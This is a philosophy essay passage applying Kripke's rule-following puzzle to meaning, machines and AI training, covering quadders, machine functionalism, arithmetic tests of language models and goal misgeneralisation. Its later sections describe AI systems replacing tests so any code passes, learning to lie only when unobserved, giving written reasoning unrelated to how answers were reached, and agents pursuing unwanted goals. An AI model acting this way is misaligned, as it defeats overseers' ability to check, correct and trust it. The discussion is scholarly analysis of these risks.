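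Gibbard still has to explain why we would need a normative concept for a natural fact. He answers that we use the concept of meaning both to explain what people say and to guide us in engaging with them. He uses the word "mass" to show that the explanation can be settled while the guidance is not. In Einstein's physics, a body's rest mass stays the same, while its relativistic mass grows with its speed. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, a body with a rest mass of 4 kilograms has a relativistic mass of 5. At everyday speeds the two are almost equal, so what Newton's followers said about "mass" fits both, much as a speaker's past sums fit both addition and quaddition. Gibbard has heard knowledgeable people insist that the Newtonians meant rest mass, and others that they meant relativistic mass. These people could agree on every cause of what the Newtonians said, but Gibbard thinks they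 would still disagree about which sentences to accept if one is a Newtonian considering whether Einstein was right. Horwich thinks they would have nothing left to disagree about, because what the Newtonians meant was indeterminate.

### The comparison with Moore and Mackie

Jamie Dreier, in *The Normative Explanation of Normativity* (2022), compares this sort of disagreement with Moore's open question about whether something is good. Dreier imagines two philosophers who know everything about how a woman called Carla uses "+", apart from what she means by it. One thinks she means addition, and the other quaddition. A plausible explanation is that they disagree about what she ought to say when the numbers are large. Dreier does not regard this as conclusive. Alternatively, one philosopher may be talking about the function that best fits Carla's own dispositions, and the other about the one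 that best fits her community's. We could test this by giving them a separate word for each function. If they then had nothing left to argue about, their dispute would have been verbal.

With the perfect adder, they would have much less to argue about. Her own dispositions favour addition in every case, and we can suppose that her neighbours' do too. If someone knew all this and still asked whether she *really* meant addition, it is hard to say what they would be wondering. Moore's question, by contrast, seems to stay open however much one learns about the thing. If so, ordinary doubts about what people mean may come from gaps in the natural facts about them rather than from a gap between "is" and "ought". A non-reductionist might still feel that the question about the adder is open, but would have to say more about what it means.

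Moore concluded that goodness is real but not natural. Mackie agreed that people talk as though there were such a property, but he thought it would be too strange to exist, because it would have to attract anyone who recognised it, whatever they wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on the obligation formulation, Kripke's sceptic can argue about meaning as Mackie did about morality. If meaning something implied an obligation that bound every speaker whatever she wanted, and no natural fact could impose such an obligation, then one would have to accept that facts about meaning are non-natural, as Moore thought about goodness, or that there are none, as Mackie thought.

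The parallel with Mackie is closest if meaning has to motivate people. In 1989, Boghossian asked dispositional theorists to show how a disposition could amount to something "we would be inherently motivated to satisfy". That sounds like the property Mackie found strange, but a liar can mean addition by "plus" and have no desire to give the sum. If meaning doesn't have to motivate, using a word correctly is no stranger than performing a sonata correctly. As Boghossian complained, Kripke never shows that meaning is strange in Mackie's way.

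A defender of Kripke may reply that the comparison with water is unfair. Chemists who identify water with H₂O can explain why a collection of these molecules freezes, boils and falls as rain, and so why H₂O deserves the name "water". Kripke asks for something similar when he says that a meaning fact must "show" how the speaker's answer is justified. On this reading, he wants a theory to make sense of the concept of meaning, including the part about what speakers should do, and an unexplained identity between meaning and a disposition would not be enough.

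This is a good reply to anyone who asserts that meaning is a certain disposition and offers only a comparison with water in support. But it leaves Kripke's sceptic with a difficulty. If he wants an analysis of the concept, his failure to find one shows only that we can't define "means" in natural terms. Few words have such definitions, and we don't conclude that they describe nothing. If he wants the fact that makes it true that a speaker means addition, he has to show that there is no such fact. A gap between two concepts does not show this without a further premise that connects gaps between concepts with gaps in the world. Kripke accepted a premise of this kind when he argued that pain is not a state of the brain.

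### Creatures physically like us

Hattiangadi (2024), in *Quadders and Zombies*, turns that argument against physicalism about meaning, the view that the physical facts settle what everyone means. She asks us to consider creatures that are physically exactly like us and have nothing added to their physical nature. *Quadders* are creatures of this kind who mean quaddition by "plus". *Zombies* are creatures of this kind whose words and thoughts have no content at all. (Philosophers more often use "zombie" for a physical double that isn't conscious.) In outline, the argument is:

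1. Quadders and zombies are possible.
2. If the physical facts settled what we mean, any creature with the same physical facts would mean the same as we do, so quadders and zombies would be impossible.
3. Therefore, the physical facts do not settle what we mean.

Hattiangadi had earlier rejected semantic obligations, so she is unlikely to think that the physical facts leave out something that is an obligation to give the sum. Her conclusion would also count against more theories than Kripke's normativity objection does. Even Gibbard's separation of concept from property would not help, because meaning addition could not consist in any physical property.

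A physicalist can accept that some physical doubles mean nothing. Millikan says that a double formed by chance means nothing because it lacks a history. The doubles refute physicalism only if they share our past and our surroundings as well as our bodies. Physicalists have to deny that quadders of *this* kind are possible, and the natural way is to say we can imagine them only because we don't know what meaning consists in. *2d reductio* points out that, similarly, someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O may be able to conceive of water being something else, but this doesn't show that it could have been.

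Kripke answered this move in the case of pain. When we seem to imagine water that isn't H₂O, we are really imagining some other liquid that looks and tastes like water. We can't explain away imagined pain this way, because anything that feels like pain *is* pain. Meaning seems closer to water. There is nothing it feels like to mean addition, and Ginsborg's example of a speaker who has come to mean quaddition without noticing suggests that someone can mean one function while everything seems to them as it would if they meant the other.

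So a physicalist can say that we imagine people who behave exactly as we do, and then *interpret* their word "plus" as standing for quaddition. We can do this, just as we can interpret our own neighbours this way, but that does not show that the interpretation could be true. Hattiangadi could reply that if the physical facts made it false, someone should be able to say how. That is a fair demand, but it brings us back to the problem of finding a theory that meets the extensionality condition.

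Another reply adapts an argument about consciousness. Frankish, in *The Anti-Zombie Argument*, tries to neutralise the argument from zombies with a parallel argument *for* physicalism. He asks us to conceive of "anti-zombies", who are purely physical and nevertheless conscious. For meaning, we would conceive of purely physical doubles of ourselves who mean addition by "plus" because of the physical facts alone. If such doubles are possible, those facts are enough for meaning addition, and since quadders share the same facts, quadders are impossible. Both kinds of creature seem conceivable, but they can't both be possible. Hattiangadi might say that we cannot really conceive of physical facts being enough until someone explains how they could be. A physicalist can equally say that we cannot really conceive of their *not* being enough until we know what meaning is, so neither side can win by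 appealing to what we can conceive.

Either of two results would do much to settle the matter. One is a theory that explains how physical facts fix the meaning of "plus" so clearly that quadders no longer seem possible. The other is a general proof that no such theory could succeed. Boghossian's argument from finitude is the best-known attempt at such a proof, but it relies on gaps in what finite speakers are disposed to say, so it does not apply to the perfect adder.

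Hattiangadi's argument could still apply to the perfect adder. Imagine that she has a physical double who means quaddition. The double would answer "125" to 68 + 57, confirm it with marbles and correct anyone who said "5", and she would be wrong every time. She would make such mistakes forever, in every sum with a number above 56, without any tendency to notice them. Someone who cannot believe this should suspect that quadders seem possible among us only because our dispositions don't cover every sum. Anyone who still finds it possible thinks that a complete and faultless set of dispositions would leave open which function a speaker means, and must then say what else could settle it.

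## Machines and goals that must extend to new cases

Kripke argued that the physical facts about a machine do not settle which function it computes. This applies even to a pocket calculator, which resembles the perfect adder in some ways. It doesn't get tired or forget to carry, and an engineer can explain its answers without mentioning meaning. Kripke discusses machines in his 1982 book because someone might try to answer the sceptic by pointing to a machine that embodies the function she means. He returned to the subject in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, works from a transcript of one of these lectures and reports that Kripke was speaking for himself there, not for Wittgenstein.

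Kripke's target in the lectures was *functionalism*, which explains mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. In the version Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s, a mind is like a program that can run on different hardware. An old adding machine and an electronic one both carry 1, the first by turning a gear and the second by sending a pulse. On this view, a person adds if her brain runs a program for addition. Kripke asks what makes it true that a physical object is running that program rather than another.

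### Why a malfunction depends on a purpose

If the test for whether a machine multiplies is that it gives the product of any two numbers we enter, no machine with a fixed amount of memory can pass, although such a machine can add. If it receives the digits of two numbers in pairs, starting from the right, it only has to remember whether to carry 1, however long the numbers are. To multiply, it would have to remember more and more as the numbers got longer.

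One could say instead that the machine runs a program that would give every product if memory were unlimited. But a program is abstract, and any physical machine that runs it will sometimes go wrong and eventually break down. Burgess illustrates the problem with *nultiplication*, which gives the product of two numbers if both are below some limit N, and otherwise gives 0. If N is a power of ten greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, nobody will ever enter a number that large, so everything the machine ever does will fit nultiplication as well as it fits multiplication.

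Kripke argues that we can't tell whether a machine is malfunctioning until we know which program it is supposed to run, because malfunctioning means failing to do what it is supposed to do. If it answers 0 for two enormous numbers, it is faulty as a multiplier but works correctly as a nultiplier. So saying that it would give the product of larger numbers if it didn't malfunction already assumes that it is supposed to multiply. Burgess thinks this is the most important point in the lecture.

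The same is true of more ordinary faults. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, points out that a machine with a stuck gear may be doing what some eccentric program requires, so that it would be malfunctioning if the gear did *not* stick. One of Feser's readers mentions a pocket calculator that displays "Error" when a sum is too large for it. We would normally say that the calculator adds and has reached the limit of its capacity. But its makers could have wanted a device that gives sums up to a limit and "Error" beyond it, in which case it would be working correctly.

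We can settle which program a calculator is meant to follow by asking what its designers intended. We couldn't do this if the calculator had fallen from the sky, as Kripke puts it, and a brain has no human designer. Most functionalists do not want to say that God designed the brain. Burgess adds that this would help us only if God had told us which program he had in mind. Feser also objects that if God were the designer, what our thoughts are about would depend on God's mind rather than ours, just as the meaning of a printed sentence depends on people rather than the ink.

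### Whether the circuits can settle it

Several of Feser's readers reply that anyone who understands computers could open the machine, inspect its circuits and see that it adds. Another reader asks in response what a circuit is doing if it turns the inputs 0101 and 1010 into 1111. In binary, this looks like 5 + 10 = 15, but that depends on which voltage stands for 1 and which for 0. If we swap them, the inputs become 1010 and 0101, the output becomes 0000, and the same circuit turns 10 and 5 into 0.

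This objection is weaker when the machine is connected to the world. If a robot hands over 15 marbles after receiving 5 and then 10, we can't turn the 15 marbles into none by reading its voltages differently. Inspecting a machine also helps us tell whether it multiplies or nultiplies, because a machine built to nultiply needs a part that compares numbers with N. If we find no such part, and the machine fails on large numbers only because it runs out of memory, we can naturally call it a multiplier with too little memory.

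Kripke could accept this as an account of how the machine works and still ask why running out of memory is a failure. A worn gear that sometimes skips a carry is as much a part of the machine as any other. An engineer who described every part, including that gear, could predict all the machine's answers, but nothing in her description would make any of them a mistake. To call the gear worn, and not just unusually shaped, she has to appeal to what the machine is for.

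*Miscomputing Individualistically* supports Kripke's view that we need to know what a machine is computing before we can identify an error in its computation. A machine with a dead battery isn't computing wrongly, because it isn't computing at all. To miscompute, a machine has to compute something and violate a norm for that computation.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that computational theories can escape Kripke's criticism without circularity if we make a very minor addition to the usual definition of physical computation. Any such addition risks having to say which conditions count as normal for the machine, as Warren's theory did for speakers. Other philosophers would look for the standard in biological functions or in the naturalness of multiplication. Burgess doesn't know how Kripke would answer the appeal to naturalness, but he finds that appeal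 hard to believe himself. He also cannot see how Kripke's argument extends to Lewis's version of functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its typical causes and effects without using programs.

### What changes when people train a machine

The designer of a calculator decides what each part will do, so we can compare the machine with the designer's plan. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems have no such plan. Their makers start with a *neural network*, a large collection of simple units with adjustable connections. They give it examples, score its outputs, and let a program adjust the connections to improve the scores, which produces a function that nobody wrote down.

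In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network called SmartCredit. It gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage because of it. The network has about 150,000 connections. Programmers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to predict people's political affiliation or their favourite films. Lucie reasonably asks what makes "550" an assessment of her credit, and the bank can't answer her by showing her all the calculations.

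Cappelen and Dever look for an answer in the network's causal history. They draw on Kripke, but on his theory of how words refer to things, not on his sceptic. The sceptic's puzzle becomes relevant when SmartCredit has to assess people unlike those in the old cases. Suppose the human assessors were unfair to people who had recently moved house. There are then three questions to ask about the score it gives to someone who has just moved:

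- *Correctness:* what score should she get? The bank wanted to know who would repay a loan, so this depends on whether she would.
- *Learning:* which function has the network learned? It may have learned to predict repayment, or to predict what the assessors would have said.
- *Reliability:* how consistently does the network apply what it has learned? Even if it has learned to predict repayment, it may do so badly for unusual applicants.

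A calculator's designer can help with all three because her plan specifies what the machine should do and explains how it does it. The bank's intentions determine which scores are correct, but they give us much less reason to believe that the network has learned what the bank wanted. We have to find that out from its behaviour or inner workings.

### Sums longer than any in training

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's puzzle to language models, neural networks that learn to continue text. They compare a model's training examples to a speaker's past sums and argue that success on a finite test doesn't show which rule the model has acquired. This is true even if the test examples are unfamiliar, because there are still only finitely many of them. Like Kripke, they use addition, because we can specify the right answers independently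 of what the model does.

One set of experiments used six models that had already learned from ordinary text. Two versions of each model were trained on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a certain length. One version was given the sums as ordinary text, and the other had extra machinery that gave it information about the structure of each number. The models were then tested on numbers up to the same length, one or two digits longer, and three or four digits longer. An answer counted as right only if every digit was right. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the percentage of right answers with ordinary text, and the second is the percentage with the extra machinery.

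| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2 / 99.5 | 0 / 58.3 | 0 / 1.4 |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4 / 100 | 0 / 59.0 | 0 / 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 / 99.3 | 15.9 / 59.3 | 0 / 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 / 97.7 | 0.1 / 26.7 | 0 / 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 / 98.5 | 0 / 73.4 | 0 / 10.4 |
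| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 / 99.1 | 13.6 / 33.6 | 2.3 / 8.2 |

The rule for adding doesn't change when numbers get longer, but the models' performance collapses. Another kind of help, information about which column each digit belonged to, worked better. When Barman and colleagues gave it to Qwen3-0.6B, the model got 34.2 per cent of the longest sums right. This information only makes the model more likely to extend its examples in the usual way. They stress that it does not include a procedure for carrying.

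These results are mainly about reliability. Kripke's sceptic makes no predictions about how well anyone will add, although Barman and colleagues say that the puzzle about plus and quus predicts the collapse. The sceptic would ask the same question about the perfect adder and about a model that got every sum right. We can count the models' answers as mistakes only because the experimenters have already decided that the task is addition.

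The results also don't show that the models learned some function other than addition. People who mean addition get long sums wrong too. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has acquired the rule to get gradually worse as the numbers grow, not to fail suddenly. That expectation is reasonable for people, but a model may have trouble taking in numbers of an unfamiliar length. They acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate this problem from a failure to apply the procedure.

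Researchers tried to read the sum from the internal state of Llama-3.2-1B just before it answered. After training on ordinary text, they could identify the sum's last digit only 12.7 per cent of the time, little better than chance. After training with the extra machinery, they could do so 84.8 per cent of the time, but the model still failed on longer numbers. This shows that a system can learn to represent part of the right answer without learning a procedure that works at every length.

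### Finding a formula and using it

Barman and colleagues also tested *abstraction*, which in their experiments meant finding the general formula behind a particular problem. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for these four numbers, her daily income is (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*. In a matching problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 and 53 of them for other purposes, and sells the rest for $17 each. The same formula gives the laboratory's income as (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = $3,485.

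Ten models were tested on 214 pairs of problems like this. Each model had to find the formula for one problem and then use it to solve the other. In a separate test, it solved the second problem directly. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B got 91.6 and 90.2 per cent right when they solved the problems directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 per cent when they had to find and use a formula. So two models can give almost equally good answers and still differ in how well they find and apply the general rule behind them.

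The researchers then made the numbers in the second problem much larger, with up to 13 digits, which made the arithmetic harder but left the formulas unchanged. Qwen3-32B had found the right formula for 191 of the 214 pairs. It solved 181 of these 191 problems with the original numbers, but only 90 with the large ones. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct still found the right formula more than 85 per cent of the time, but got only 2.3 per cent of the final answers right.

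Much of this decline probably comes from difficulty with arithmetic rather than with abstraction. Qwen3-32B got 36.4 per cent of the problems with large numbers right when it solved them directly and 43.5 per cent when it used its formula, so the arithmetic was hard for it either way. The experiment is better evidence that knowing a formula and calculating with it are different abilities, as they are in people too. A schoolchild can know that the area of a field is its length times its width and still get the multiplication wrong.

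Another experiment is more relevant to the justification formulation. Barman and colleagues gave models a step-by-step rule for adding two numbers and asked them to write down the result of each step. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B gave the right sum 90 times out of 100, but carried out the steps correctly in only 24 of those cases. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a 0 at every step, which led to 100,000, and then gave the correct answer, 96,460. The written steps would be the obvious reasons to cite for that answer, but they can't have been how the model reached it. With 35-digit numbers, it gave the right sum 39 per cent of the time.

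The largest model in the study was Llama-3.1-70B, which has 70 billion adjustable values. The researchers switched off the mode in which Qwen3 models reason at length before they answer. They did not test any of the leading models of 2026, so their figures don't measure how reliably those models add.

### The coin and the wall

Everyone agrees on which answers to addition problems are right, but a goal for a system that acts is often harder to specify. In *reinforcement learning*, programmers write a *reward function* that scores what the system does, and the system learns to act in ways that raise its score.

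Suppose we train an agent in a corridor with ten squares. It starts on square 5, the coin is always on square 10 next to the right-hand wall, and the agent scores 1 if it touches the coin. "Reach the coin" and "reach the wall" then earn the same score in every round of training. Now we move the coin to square 2:

| Where the coin is | Score of an agent that seeks the coin | Score of an agent that seeks the wall |
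|---|---|---|
| Square 10, as in training | 1 | 1 |
| Square 2 | 1 | 0 |

The reward function assigns each agent a score when the coin is on square 2, so it isn't ambiguous here. But the agent learned from the scores it received in training, and those fit both goals, much as a speaker's past answers fit both addition and quaddition.

Whether the agent acted correctly is a separate question. If the designers wanted it to get the coin, it did the wrong thing by going to the wall. But they may have wanted an agent that walks to the end of corridors, and used the coin only to mark the end. In that case the agent did what they wanted, although it scored 0, and the fault lies in the reward function. We can't work out from the scores which the designers meant, but we can ask them.

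Moving the coin also gives us evidence about what the agent has learned. If the agent walks straight to the wall, it probably wasn't seeking the coin. If it goes to the coin, we have ruled out one rival goal but not all of them, since it may have learned to seek coins only in corridors with ten squares. If it sets off towards the coin but falls into a hole on the way, it may be seeking the coin but doing so unreliably.

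In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues tried a similar experiment with the video game CoinRun. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then placed it elsewhere. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles on the way. The agents had kept their skill, so unreliability was a poor explanation of their behaviour.

Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. *Reward Function Design*, a guide for researchers, distinguishes it from *specification gaming*, in which the reward function gives a high score to something the programmer didn't want. Suppose a program earns points for writing code that passes certain tests, and it replaces the tests with ones that any code would pass. It gets a high score without writing good code. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function may be good, but the system judges its plans by what it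 learned from past rewards, which can lead to bad choices in new situations. It may be too late to correct the system afterwards if, for example, its plan was to change the reward function.

The guide also describes a case with two similar-looking goals that differs from the coin case. Programmers might penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, hoping it will learn not to lie, but it may learn not to get caught. These two goals would earn the same scores only if the programmers caught every lie. If some lies succeed and earn a reward, training favours lying when nobody will notice. A sceptic about addition has to interpret the record in an unusual way, but here the unwanted goal fits the record better than the intended one. The guide predicts, from argument rather than experiment, that rewards based only on visible behaviour will eventually produce systems that deceive people.

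### Why another specification does not settle the matter

The designers could try to remove the ambiguity with an added instruction such as "Reach the coin, wherever it is". If the system understood English as they do, this might be enough. But its response to "wherever" also depends on its training. If every coin in training was in the right half of a corridor, the system may treat "wherever" as covering only that half. The designers could then add an instruction about how to understand "wherever", but the system's response to that instruction would depend on training too.

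This is the regress that began with the marbles, when the sceptic asked whether the speaker meant count or quount. Sprevak (2008) shows in *Kripke's paradox and the Church-Turing thesis* that more basic instructions do not stop it. Even if a program for an idealised computer uses only simple operations such as "scan symbol", the sceptic can suggest that "scan" means *squan*, where to squan a symbol is to scan it unless it is "57", in which case the result is "5".

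But Sprevak also explains that the regress could end if some words already have definite meanings, because we could then use them in instructions that fix the meanings of others. The designers' problem differs from the sceptic's because the sceptic doubts that anyone means anything definite by "plus", while the designers already mean something by "coin" and "wherever", or at least have no more reason to doubt it than anyone else. Their instruction makes it correct to go to square 2, and the regress doesn't threaten that. But the regress does show that writing the instruction is not enough to make the system follow it.

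For this reason, the designers' problem is often closer to Goodman's puzzle about induction than to Kripke's puzzle about meaning. They want to predict what the system will do in new cases from what it has done in old ones. Simplicity was little use against Kripke's sceptic, but it may help here because networks learn some patterns more easily than others. Designers can also move the coin, lengthen the corridor and train the system again. The sceptic can always find another function that fits the record, but the designers only need to exclude those that training might plausibly produce.

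The comparison with Kripke becomes closer again when the designers haven't decided what they want in every case. Someone who wants a system to be fair or helpful may not know what that requires in a situation nobody has considered. Asking them what they meant may then not tell us what would be correct.

### Demski on what people value

The AI researcher Abram Demski thinks this difficulty arises for any attempt to teach machines human values. Demski distinguishes two accounts of these values. On a *descriptive* account, a person's values are some fact about her, such as what she would do in various situations or how her brain's reward systems work. On a *normative* account, any such fact is only an imperfect guide to what she ought to value, and she can always ask whether following it would be a mistake.

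Suppose a machine learns a man's values from his choices, and he often chooses to stay up late. A descriptive account based on his choices implies that he values late nights more than sleep. He might object that he is just bad at going to bed. We could instead ask what he would choose after thinking about it for a very long time. But people can go mad or change in other ways if they think for too long, as Demski points out. We would therefore need to decide which kinds of thinking count. Dispositionalists face the same difficulty when they appeal to ideal conditions.

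Demski wants a machine to learn at every level. It would learn what people value, how to interpret evidence about those values, and how to get better at interpreting it. No single kind of feedback would be final. The model is how people learn a language. Nobody can state all the rules of English, and the ones people do state don't quite fit how they speak, but children still learn to speak it well.

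Jérémy, who reviewed Demski's research agenda with two colleagues, doubts that this example works, because language as a whole has no single correct use for a learner to approach. Journalists and novelists follow different standards about facts, for example, and these can conflict. Jérémy also argues that the proposals for dealing with the levels do not end the regress. A machine that learns how to get from what people say to what they mean needs some way to check that it has learned this correctly. If it uses one principle at every level, such as a preference for simple explanations, it still needs a way to check that it is applying that principle well. A machine that accepts criticism of its own methods could avoid these problems, but what it ends up believing may depend on where it started. Jérémy does not regard this as a reason to abandon the agenda, which sets out open problems without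 claiming to have solved them.

Demski's normative account also requires more than a theory of meaning has to provide. A woman might know exactly what she means by "loyalty" and still wonder how much loyalty matters. A fact about meaning could settle which acts are loyal without settling whether she should value them. So even a complete answer to Kripke's sceptic would not establish what a machine ought to value, and the lack of such an answer is not what makes Demski's problem difficult.

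### Spizzirri's case against fixed specifications

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a fixed specification of human values cannot be enough to keep an increasingly capable and independent AI system in line with those values. The argument applies to reward functions, to written principles and to models of what people prefer. It does not rely on Kripke's sceptic, but on three other problems:

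- Facts about what people choose do not imply what they ought to choose.
- People have values, such as liberty and equality, that can conflict and have no common measure.
- Capable systems change the world, so values that people specified earlier may no longer fit it.

Each problem has a partial solution, but Spizzirri thinks the solutions undermine one another. For example, a system could keep several separate goals instead of forcing all values onto one scale, but it would still have to choose between them when it acts. And if its actions change what the goals mean in practice, the original list may no longer be right.

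Spizzirri's example of "transparency" connects the last problem to the concerns about new cases. Suppose designers train a system to be transparent by rewarding clear explanations of its reasoning. Later it becomes able to give clear explanations that are unrelated to how it reached its answer. People must now distinguish a clear explanation from a faithful one, which they did not need to do before. Qwen3-32B's written steps for 55,900 + 40,560 show how an explanation can fail to match an answer, although those steps were not a convincing explanation.

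But the example doesn't show that the earlier designers meant nothing definite by "transparent". If they had wanted to know how the system really reached its answers, a false explanation would have been wrong from the start, even if nobody had thought of the possibility. The fault would then lie in how they scored explanations. The new case would call for a decision about what to mean only if they had no view about the matter, not even an implicit one. Addition is a fixed rule that covers cases nobody has considered, so a specification can be fixed and still cover new cases.

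The argument about choices also combines two problems. Spizzirri notes that a person might choose an option out of deep conviction, on a whim, or because she misunderstood the question, and that the record of her choice would look the same. But her reason for choosing is a fact about her, and we could often find it out by asking her or watching what she does later. Even if we knew it, we would still have to decide whether her convictions were good ones, and only this second problem depends on the gap between "is" and "ought".

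Spizzirri considers several ways to escape the trap. One is to specify how to resolve conflicts between values, but people disagree about that too, so the same problem returns at a higher level. Another is to update the specification regularly. Spizzirri thinks this is an improvement, but objects that the system pursues a fixed target between updates, and that even continuous updating usually leaves the ultimate objective unchanged. On this view, the system would need to develop its values through its dealings with people and be able to revise the concepts in which it understands those values. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build such a system, and accepts that fixed specifications are often good enough for tools with limited tasks and outside supervision.

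As evidence that the danger is real, Spizzirri cites 2025 research by Lynch and colleagues, who found that leading models pursued goals their designers did not want far more often when acting as agents than in supervised tests. This is a good reason not to rely on supervised tests alone, but it doesn't show that the fixed specification caused the behavior. A model could also behave this way if it had learned the wrong goal from a good specification, or learned the right goal and applied it unreliably.

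The proposal to keep the specification open faces a difficulty much like the one Spizzirri raises for rules about resolving conflicts. A system that can revise its understanding of honesty might realize that a misleading explanation is dishonest even if every sentence in it is true. It might also conclude, after long conversations with a persuasive user, that flattering people is a form of honesty. The designers want only the first revision. If they write down how to tell the two apart, they have added a fixed specification, and if they let the system work it out, they need some reason to expect that it will judge such cases as they would.
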